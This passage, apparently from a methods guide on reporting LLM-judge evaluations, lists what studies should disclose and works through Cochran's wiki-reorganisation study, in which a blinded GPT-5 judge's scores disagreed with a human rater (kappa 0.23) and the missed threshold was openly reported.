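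- the judge's exact version and settings, the dates of the runs, and hashes of the prompt, rubric and key, with a release date for each or the name of an auditor;
- the exposure table, including the provider's terms;
- scores from the training judge and the held-out judge for every arm, and how many times anyone saw a score on the test items;
- the human sample, including its size, how the team chose it, who the raters were, and how often the judge agreed with them on tuned outputs;
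- every run, every failed check and every departure from the plan.

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a study of what LLM judges need to see, has a useful format for the last item. Its appendix lists each run's judge, sample and scoring method, and whether the researchers had committed to the run in advance.

The wiki study is a good example of reporting a failed check. Cochran reorganised a 709-page wiki to make it cheaper for an AI agent to search, and tested whether the agent's answers got worse. GPT-5 scored each of 960 answers from 0 to 8 without being told which version of the wiki the agent had used. The average was 6.30 for the original and 6.32 for the reorganised version, a difference well within the preset margin of 0.5.

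The plan also called for a person to grade a sample of the answers. If agreement with GPT-5, measured by Cohen's kappa, fell below 0.60, Cochran was to revise the rubric and regrade everything. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.23 on 144 answers. Cochran did not regrade the answers, but reported both the missed threshold and the departure from the plan.

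| Criterion | Identical marks | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 85% | 0.30 |
| Completeness | 81% | 0.56 |
| Citations | 56% | 0.10 |
| Lack of padding | 49% | 0.13 |

Part of the shortfall comes from how kappa works. If two raters each give top marks to 90% of answers and the same lower mark to the rest, they will agree 82% of the time by chance, so even 85% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.17. This could explain the low figure for correctness. But the judge and the human really did disagree on citations and padding, where the human was more lenient.

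Cochran argues that regrading could not have changed the most delicate comparison, because the judge wasn't told which version it was grading. Blinding alone doesn't establish this, because the reorganised wiki produced answers with less padding, and a rubric that penalised padding less would have narrowed its lead on that criterion. But Cochran also reports the comparison on correctness and completeness alone, where the reorganised version scored 0.18 points lower, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.33. That whole interval is within the original margin of 0.5, but its upper end exceeds the stricter margin of 0.25 that would suit a scale half as long.

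Cochran designed the study and was also the human rater, so the check was less independent than it should have been. Cochran disclosed this too, so readers can see that the main result probably holds, that the reorganisation may have made answers slightly less correct and complete, and that someone else should grade the next sample.
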